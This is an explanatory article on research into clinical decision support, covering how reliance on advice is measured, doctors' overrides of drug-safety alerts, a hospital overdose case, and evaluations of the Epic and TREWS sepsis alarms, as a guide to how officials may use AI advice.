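# What clinical decision support tells us about how officials will use AI advice

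## What decision support is and how reliance on it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or a warning about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches the patient's details against a store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or a recommendation, and the clinician decides. Hospitals have used such programs for decades, so researchers have had time to record how doctors ignore the advice, trust it too much, or type in whatever will produce the answer they want. Government staff are now getting advice from AI systems too, and this research is among the longest records of how trained people respond to a machine's recommendation when the final decision is theirs.

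The software takes several forms. The simplest applies a fixed rule, such as a notice that a patient with asthma should not get a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. This example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some of these programs as medical devices. A risk score combines several facts into one number, such as the chance of a future cardiovascular event given weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. An image-reading aid marks a spot on a scan that might be a nodule. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can take a case history in ordinary words and reply with likely diagnoses and reasons for them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, that fluent, persuasive text can win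 people over to a wrong answer. Language models therefore carry a risk that a one-line drug warning hardly has.

Research on decision support programs began in the late 1950s, according to *International visualization analysis of research hotspots and development trends*, a 2025 review. In the early 1970s the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program that estimated the probability of each possible cause of acute abdominal pain from the patient's symptoms. MYCIN followed at Stanford University in the mid-1970s. It used several hundred if-then rules to work out which bacteria a patient probably had and which antibiotics to give, but it never entered routine use. The 2025 review dates the world's first system to Stanford in those years, which seems to overlook the earlier Leeds program. Sutton and colleagues write that programs of that period took a lot of time to use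 and connected poorly with other systems, and that many stayed inside universities. Once doctors began ordering drugs electronically, software could check every order, and warnings about drug interactions became one of the most widespread kinds of decision support. Systems that learn patterns from data, instead of following rules written by experts, came later. In 2020 Sutton and colleagues wrote that these systems were not yet in widespread use, but by January 2026 Warren and colleagues were describing language models as increasingly popular aids for high-stakes decisions.

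Officials here are people who make or prepare decisions for a public authority, including case workers ruling on benefit claims, judges, intelligence analysts and heads of government. Like doctors, they have training and judgment of their own, receive recommendations about the case at hand, often in a hurry, and answer for the result. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats clinicians making diagnoses and judges setting bail as examples of the same arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a person can override it, meaning dismiss it and proceed against it. The comparison is limited because a doctor sees many similar patients and often learns how they fared, while a minister may face a given kind of crisis only once. Medicine is still useful for comparison because it has decades of counted decisions, far more than government has.

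### Four outcomes and two measures

A person relies on advice when they act on it. This is easiest to see when the advice contradicts a judgment they have already made. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation. Its 46 lay participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, saw a program's answer, and could then revise their own.

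If a patient has influenza, someone who first diagnoses dengue but switches to influenza on the program's advice shows correct AI reliance. Someone who sticks with dengue despite that advice shows under-reliance, which means keeping a wrong judgment when the advice is right. If the person first diagnoses influenza and the program's advice is dengue, keeping the influenza diagnosis is correct self-reliance. Switching to dengue is over-reliance, which means giving up a correct judgment to follow wrong advice.

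The scheme comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who built two ratios on it:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

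Each ratio runs from 0 to 100%. A person with calibrated reliance, who follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, scores high on both. Scoring high on just one is easy, since always following advice gives 100% on the first ratio and always rejecting it gives 100% on the second.

Measures of reliance leave out cases in which the person and the software agree from the start. If the doctor's first diagnosis and the program's are both influenza, and the doctor records influenza, nobody can tell whether the doctor used the advice or kept to the first diagnosis.

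### Trust and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Most use a definition that goes back to John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust tends to raise reliance, but people can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, as Schoeffer and colleagues put it. Warren and colleagues add another motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. An official might follow a system they think poorly of because following it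 is easier to defend afterwards.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it produces over-reliance. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. Errors of omission are harder to fit into the four outcomes because a silent alarm is easy to overlook as advice. But a nurse who would have checked on a patient, and didn't because the monitor stayed quiet, has relied on the monitor. The FDA also holds that automation bias grows in urgent situations because the user has no time to weigh other information, so it does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The claim about urgency is plausible and bears directly on governments in a crisis, but it is a regulator's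 premise for a legal rule rather than an experimental result.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose an official has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether applicants meet the conditions for a permit. Alone, the official gets 70 right and the AI gets 85 right. An AI that outperforms the person it advises is no longer far-fetched, since AI already beats doctors on some diagnostic tests. Both are right in 62 cases, only the official in 8, only the AI in 23, and neither in 7. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the official and the AI agree in those 7 cases and disagree in 31. If the official never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the number of correct final decisions depends only on what the official does in those 31 cases.

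| What the official does when the AI disagrees | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Follows it 80% of the time, regardless of merit | 80% | 20% | 82 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Follows it in 90% of cases where it is right and 40% where it is wrong | 90% | 60% | 87.5 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 100% | 100% | 93 |

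Each total is 62, plus 23 times relative AI reliance, plus 8 times relative self-reliance. For the second row that makes 62 + 18.4 + 1.6 = 82. This official consults the AI and uses some independence, but does worse than one who always follows the AI, whose total would be 85. Following advice at any fixed rate regardless of merit gives a weighted average of 70 and 85, which cannot exceed 85. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that a person who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones will on average never beat an AI that is better than chance.

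A person can add accuracy here only by telling good advice from bad. The official in the fourth row follows good advice more often than bad, and so beats plain deference by 2.5 decisions. An official who rejects 10% of the good advice loses 2.3 right decisions and, with only 8 AI errors to catch, must catch at least 29% of them to make up the loss. An official who accepts less than about 65% of the good advice cannot match plain deference even by catching every error. The better the AI is relative to the person, the less good advice the person can reject before doing worse than plain deference.

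An override rate, the usual statistic in research on drug-safety alerts, cannot show on its own whether reliance is good. The officials in the second and fourth rows reject the AI's answer in 20% and 23% of disagreements, yet one of them gets 5.5 more decisions right. A 20% override rate can mean anywhere from 78.8 right decisions, if every override rejects good advice, to 91.2, if every override rejects bad advice. The range is wider when the AI is less accurate. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right in seven of ten decisions, and a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations may get as few as four decisions right or as many as ten.

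### Reading the measures

If someone follows advice at a fixed rate regardless of its merit, the two ratios add up to 100%, like the 80% and 20% in the table. Any ability to tell good advice from bad raises the sum.

Schemmer and colleagues paid 200 people on an online platform to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the software's verdict, and could then change their answer. The software was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. In the group that saw only the verdict, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance), and people whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance). These figures add up to 101.5%, and they would add up to 100% if people kept their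 first answer equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The second figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' view that people could pick out wrong advice and reject it, though group averages allow only a rough check. Participants mostly kept their first answer whatever the software told them, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.94%.

A second group also saw the words that had weighed most in each verdict. Its ratios, 38.87% and 69.45%, add up to 108%, which suggests a slight ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Both groups reported nearly the same trust in the software, 4.45 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behavior.

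Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that labeling errors one case at a time can point to the wrong remedy. For example, the official who follows 80% of contrary advice makes 6.4 errors of over-reliance and 4.6 of under-reliance, which suggests that the official should be more skeptical. But an official who cannot tell good advice from bad would make more correct decisions by following the AI more often, up to 85 with full deference.

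Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often a person follows the AI in disagreements from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They compare both with what an ideally rational decision-maker would do with the same information. If the permit files contained enough to settle every disagreement, that decision-maker would follow the AI in 23 of 31 disagreements, or 74%, and get 93 decisions right. The official who gets 82 right falls 11 short, with 1.8 of those lost by following the AI too often and 9.2 by following it in the wrong cases. If the files contained nothing useful, the ideal rate would be 100%, and the same official would be following the AI too little.

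This seems right, so when a doctor or an official accepts bad advice, we should ask whether they had grounds to doubt it. Under the four outcomes, accepting bad advice counts as over-reliance whether the person ignored grounds for doubt or had none and made a reasonable decision.

The measures also require a record of the person's judgment before they saw the advice, which most workplaces never collect. A doctor or a case worker typically sees the file and the recommendation together. Schoeffer and colleagues study that arrangement because it is common, and they also note that people asked for an answer first may anchor on it. Most laboratory studies still ask for one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them participants decided before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, which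 is a reason to give more weight to studies of practicing clinicians and officials where they exist.

Because both ratios leave out agreements, they also miss the 7 cases in the permit example where the official and the AI are wrong together. People tend to examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), so shared errors may be the hardest kind to catch.

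Both ratios can be computed only when someone can find out the right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had tested these measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed answer, and they warn that the open-ended output of language models often has none. A biopsy can settle whether a spot on a scan was cancer, and a later audit may settle whether an applicant qualified for a permit. But nobody can compute either ratio when a head of government takes an AI system's advice and holds back from a military strike, because no later fact shows what the strike would have brought.

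## Drug-safety alerts that doctors override

Hospital software logs each drug-safety warning and what the doctor did next, so researchers can count tens of thousands of responses. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Judging whether they were right to do so takes longer, because someone has to review the patient's record, and researchers have done that for far fewer warnings.

### How an alert fires

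When a doctor prescribes on a computer, the software checks the drug, dose and frequency against a table of drug knowledge and the patient's record. If the order breaks a rule, and the hospital has set its threshold low enough for that rule to count, an alert opens over the order form. The alert may concern an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs, a dose outside the normal range, a drug the patient already takes, or kidneys too weak to clear the drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts.

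Closing the alert window may take a single click. Many systems also prompt the doctor to pick a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor" or "Patient tolerated before." An eye doctor quoted in EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, always enters "Benefit outweighs risk" because dismissing the message takes much less effort than getting it suppressed. A stricter kind of alert, called a hard stop, blocks the order until someone else, usually a pharmacist, permits it.

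The number of warnings depends heavily on a hospital's settings. About 8% of orders set off an alert in one American study discussed below, and 26% did in another. Primary care clinicians in the Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention caused by too many warnings of little use.

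### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he was due one tablet of the antibiotic Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) but took 38½. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, interviewed staff and reconstructed the error in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

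In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber retells how a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor still in training, to correct her order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the form kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. An alert popped up when she signed. She had dozens of unfinished tasks, assumed the alert was another clinically insignificant one, and clicked out of it. According to PSNet, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts."

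The order went back to the pharmacy signed by a licensed physician. A robot picked out the tablets, and Wachter noted that a person doing the same job might have found something odd and asked about it.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose was odd. She had worked at the hospital for ten months, was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, and had given this drug only as a liquid or intravenously. She thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen showed 39 tablets as the intended dose. She thought the boy might be in a research program. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed all 39. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

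The resident relied too little on the alert, and the nurse relied too much on the scan. An instruction to trust the software more might have saved the boy at the first step, but it would have done nothing at the last one, where the nurse already trusted it too much.

The resident and the nurse could also each suppose that someone else was checking the dose. The resident's order still had to pass through the pharmacy, and by the time it reached the nurse, a doctor had signed it and the pharmacy had filled it. But the barcode scan only compares the tablets with the order, and these matched, so the scan confirmed the wrong dose. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes physicians, pharmacists and nurses all carrying out what the electronic record showed. Wachter's explanation is that people have "gotten so used to it being righter than we are."

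Wachter chose this one case because it went badly wrong, and the staff explained it in hindsight. It shows how a chain of checks can fail, but not how often a dismissed alert leads to harm.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Override rates in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled the available studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found a rate of 79.8%. That is not far below the 89.4% that *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) reported for severe interactions at five American practices. The pooled figure mixes old and new studies, so it cannot show a trend, but it does not suggest that doctors have started heeding most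 of these warnings.

Nanji and colleagues, in a study included in Poly and colleagues' review, examined 157,483 alerts that outpatient doctors received on about two million medication orders between 2009 and 2011. The doctors overrode 82,889 (52.6%) of the alerts. Reviewers checked 600 of these overrides against the patients' charts, using criteria they had developed for each kind of alert, and judged 53% appropriate. If those 600 are typical, the doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

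The results vary widely around the average. The first two columns of figures below come from the tables in Poly and colleagues' review, and the last is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were wrong.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
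| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, even though overriding was nearly always right for the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong for the kidney alerts.

A higher override rate can go with fewer wrong dismissals. At an academic center in late 2013, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts and a pharmacist judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 15% of alerts. In a study of kidney-dosing alerts for outpatients, doctors overrode fewer alerts, 78.2%, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly dismissed about 55% of alerts. Healthcare Dive reported a study of hospital inpatients in which doctors overrode nearly three-fourths of alerts and 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

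Whether an override counts as appropriate depends on the researchers' criteria and on which overrides they examine. Three intensive care studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported that 0%, 82% and 84% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate. The study with 0% looked only at alerts that clinicians had dismissed as inaccurate. It shows that they were wrong to call those alerts inaccurate, but it provides little evidence about interaction overrides in general. Reviewers within a study agreed well with one another, but different studies may still have used different standards.

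Some evidence suggests that wrongly overriding alerts can harm patients. In one of the intensive-care studies, summarized on PSNet, most overrides were appropriate and caused no harm. The researchers found seven adverse drug events, which were more likely when the clinician was wrong to override the alert. In a study of antibiotic prescriptions, also summarized on PSNet, overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. This evidence is thin, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included assessed clinical outcomes.

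These studies also seldom measure over-reliance on the software, because reviewers usually examine the alerts that doctors dismissed rather than those they obeyed. If a doctor cancels a good prescription because of a mistaken warning, the log records the alert as a success.

### No agreed measure of fatigue

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but researchers have no agreed way to tell whether it is present. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures the supposed cause, not the effect. Ten reviews reported override rates, and three reported how many overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues had made the same criticism a few months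 earlier, adding that the most common reason doctors select for overriding an alert, "Will monitor," gives little insight into whether they were fatigued.

Ray and colleagues argue that the override rate is a poor proxy for alert fatigue. If doctors had stopped paying attention, they would dismiss all kinds of alerts at a similar rate, and would wrongly override the most useful kind most often. But the outpatient doctors in the table overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. They may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions and kidney problems, or the screen may have presented those warnings badly. A hospital that mistakes poor judgment for fatigue may cut the number of interaction warnings when it should have made their seriousness clearer.

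One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors respond to appropriately, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. This measure seems sensible, but nobody has validated it yet, and it requires hospitals to review patient charts continually, which few do.

The evidence on why doctors override alerts is also incomplete. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in a study summarized on PSNet, found that primary care clinicians were more likely to override alerts when several concerned the same patient, but found no link between overrides and clinicians' overall workload. This suggests that a crowded screen is a more likely cause than a heavy workload.

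### Tiers, fewer alerts and interruptions

Doctors who miss serious warnings among trivial ones might notice them if they looked different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service in 2004 and 2005. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and did not let doctors override the most severe. The other showed them all alike. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other.

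Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that tiered alerts by severity, against 34% at the hospital that did not. However, the first hospital used a hard stop, which prevented doctors from overriding these alerts. The result for moderately severe alerts, 29% against 10%, is better evidence for tiers because doctors could override those alerts. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals over a single year, without random assignment, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. They also measured compliance without checking whether it was right for the patient.

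Sorting alerts into severity tiers helps only if the ranking is sound. An expert panel at one medical center reviewed its 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015, *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*). According to PSNet, software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts for fear of liability if a patient comes to harm without a warning. Doctors, rather than developers, have to deal with the useless alerts that remain.

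Another remedy is to switch some alerts off. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after an urban medical center stopped showing interaction alerts below the "severe" level. The share of orders that set off any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The share of alerts that doctors accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, a relative increase of 40%, but they still declined more than nine in ten.

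Even the small rise in the acceptance rate may not mean that doctors paid more attention. Multiplying the figures gives roughly 3,300 accepted alerts before the change and 2,900 after. The rate rose because the hospital removed many alerts that doctors had been ignoring, along with some they may have heeded. Doctors did get about a third fewer alerts, which is a benefit in itself.

Designers can also choose between a pop-up, which forces the doctor to respond, and a message in the margin of the screen, which lets the doctor continue. PSNet recommends interrupting only for the most severe alerts and tailoring the rest to the patient, for example by warning about a drug that harms the kidneys only when test results show that the patient is at high risk. A 2021 review of outpatient studies, summarized by Patient Safety Solutions, found that interruptive alerts influenced prescribing in most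 of them. But every interruption takes attention from something else, and family doctors in later interviews described constant interruption as itself a safety risk.

### The hard-stop trial

A randomized trial in Philadelphia tested the strictest form of interruption. It involved the antibiotic from the San Francisco case, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned doctors who ordered the two drugs together, but some doctors went ahead anyway.

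*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published in 2010. Starting in August 2006, they randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to either a new alert or the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order and labeled the combination "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Doctors could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

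The researchers counted a case as a success if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the comparison group, where the software showed no alert but recorded when it would have. The short window may have made the usual practice look worse than it was, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily take more than ten minutes to arrive.

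The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a difference between the groups remained. Under Ray and colleagues' proposal, this decline might count as alert fatigue. But the 55 clinicians received 194 alerts over six months, an average of fewer than four each, so this warning was hardly frequent enough to wear them out.

The researchers checked every month for unintended harm and found four patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive measure when it was appropriate. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The university's ethics board judged this serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical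 to withhold it from the comparison group.

The board's caution is understandable, but the trial does not settle whether the hard stop did more harm than good. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The researchers did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance is unclear. The trial did clearly show that a hard stop changes what doctors order, even when the change is wrong for the patient. Strom told HCPLive that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously," where no alternative exists, and gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

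### Careless doctors or useless alerts?

An override rate of 80% or 90% does not necessarily mean that doctors are careless. In *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, Litchfield (2025) and his colleagues reviewed nine studies of family doctors. The doctors valued the alerts as a safeguard in busy clinics, but complained that there were too many and that some were inaccurate. In some cases they doubted themselves after ignoring one. Litchfield's own description is harsher, calling the disregard of pertinent warnings "a chronic negligence."

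Good evidence supports the reply that most alerts deserve to be ignored. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) from 2019 and 2020 clinically relevant. They drew the sample from alerts for 20 frequently overridden drugs, which they expected to be less relevant, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. A low share of true alarms is normal when software searches for rare dangers, for arithmetic reasons explained in the next section. A doctor who overrode 90% of alerts like these could still be following every relevant one.

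However, a high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors are careful, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. If 92% of allergy alerts are worthless, a doctor may dismiss every one unread and 92% of those overrides will still be appropriate. To distinguish care from carelessness, researchers would need to check whether doctors heed important alerts more often than unimportant ones.

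Paterno and colleagues found that doctors at the hospital where every interaction alert looked the same accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderately severe ones. If they had been clicking blindly, they would have accepted both kinds at about the same rate, so at least some of them were reading the warnings and weighing them. They still overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts. Some of those overrides were surely justified, but reviewers in the outpatient study approved only 12% of interaction overrides, which suggests that many were not.

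## Two sepsis alarms and the problem of false alarms

In sepsis, the body's inflammatory response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the first signs are vague, and doctors often can't be certain until afterwards. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers a second reason to want early warning.

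A sepsis alarm makes a prediction, rather than checking an order against a rule as a drug-safety alert does. Its software recalculates a risk score every few minutes from vital signs, test results and other entries in the patient's record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

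Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those alarms (12%) were true, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alarm, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined patients every time the score was high, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model also added little to what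 doctors were already doing. In just 183 of the sepsis cases (7%), it flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap between the two sets of figures to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said the company built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians." Later research supported him. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The model picked out high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall but in only 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). A doctor who orders a blood culture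 already suspects an infection, so an alarm that follows the order adds nothing to that suspicion, though the doctor may take it as independent confirmation.

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold, the system would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it did miss. The company also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

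In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that the new version uses the current international definition of sepsis, which did not exist when the company built the first model. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version's area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were true, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

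The new version also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so it depends much less on the doctor's suspicion. However, their definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so all these figures leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alarm could help those patients most. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

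### TREWS and the clinicians who used it

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C. The system flags a patient with an icon in the record instead of a pop-up, and a doctor or nurse practitioner then enters whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two years the system screened 469,419 visits, raised 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. For most such systems, staff respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

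About half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were false, judging by the Johns Hopkins team's later classification of patients from their records. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated on patients with sepsis and about 25% of those on patients without it, so they told true alarms from false ones fairly well, but a large number of the alarms were false. The classification is imperfect because it depends partly on what doctors ordered, and a doctor who confirms an alert is more likely to order tests and treatment for sepsis.

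In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients and studied the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

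This comparison was not randomized. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm promptly, and they were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill for several reasons at once. Such patients may be more likely to die however the doctor responds. A ward that is slow to answer an alert may also be slow with everything else. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong. Some of the researchers also stood to earn money from the system through Bayesian Health, which licenses it.

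Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The clinicians described the system as a "second pair of eyes" and made the diagnosis themselves. All preferred it to the hospital's previous alarm, which applied a fixed rule and kept going off for patients the doctor had already assessed. None fully understood how the new system worked, but this did not bother them. They had come to trust it by watching it on their own patients, hearing from colleagues and questioning the developers. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ trouble that staff could check at the bedside, which reduced the warning time.

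Some interviewees worried about over-reliance. One said that many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and had seen it happen.

Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alarms from Epic's model in 2023, a much smaller share than for TREWS, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The paper attributes much of the difference to clinicians' part in designing TREWS. That is plausible, but accuracy must also have mattered, because about 27% of TREWS alerts are true, according to *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), more than twice the share that Wong, Otles and colleagues found for Epic's first model.

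### Randomized and later evidence

The first version of Epic's model helped patients in one randomized test. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care with or without the alarm, which also notified a pharmacist. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, written by the people who ran the project, reports that patients in the alarm group got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. After five months the team decided that withholding the alarm would be unethical. Siwicki adds in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that harmful treatments, such as overdoses of antibiotics or fluids, did not increase.

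Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit, and 600 patients is a small sample. Still, the same model had done so badly in Michigan. The pharmacist may explain part of the difference, since the alarm reached someone who could get the drug to the patient. The mix of patients may also explain some of it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

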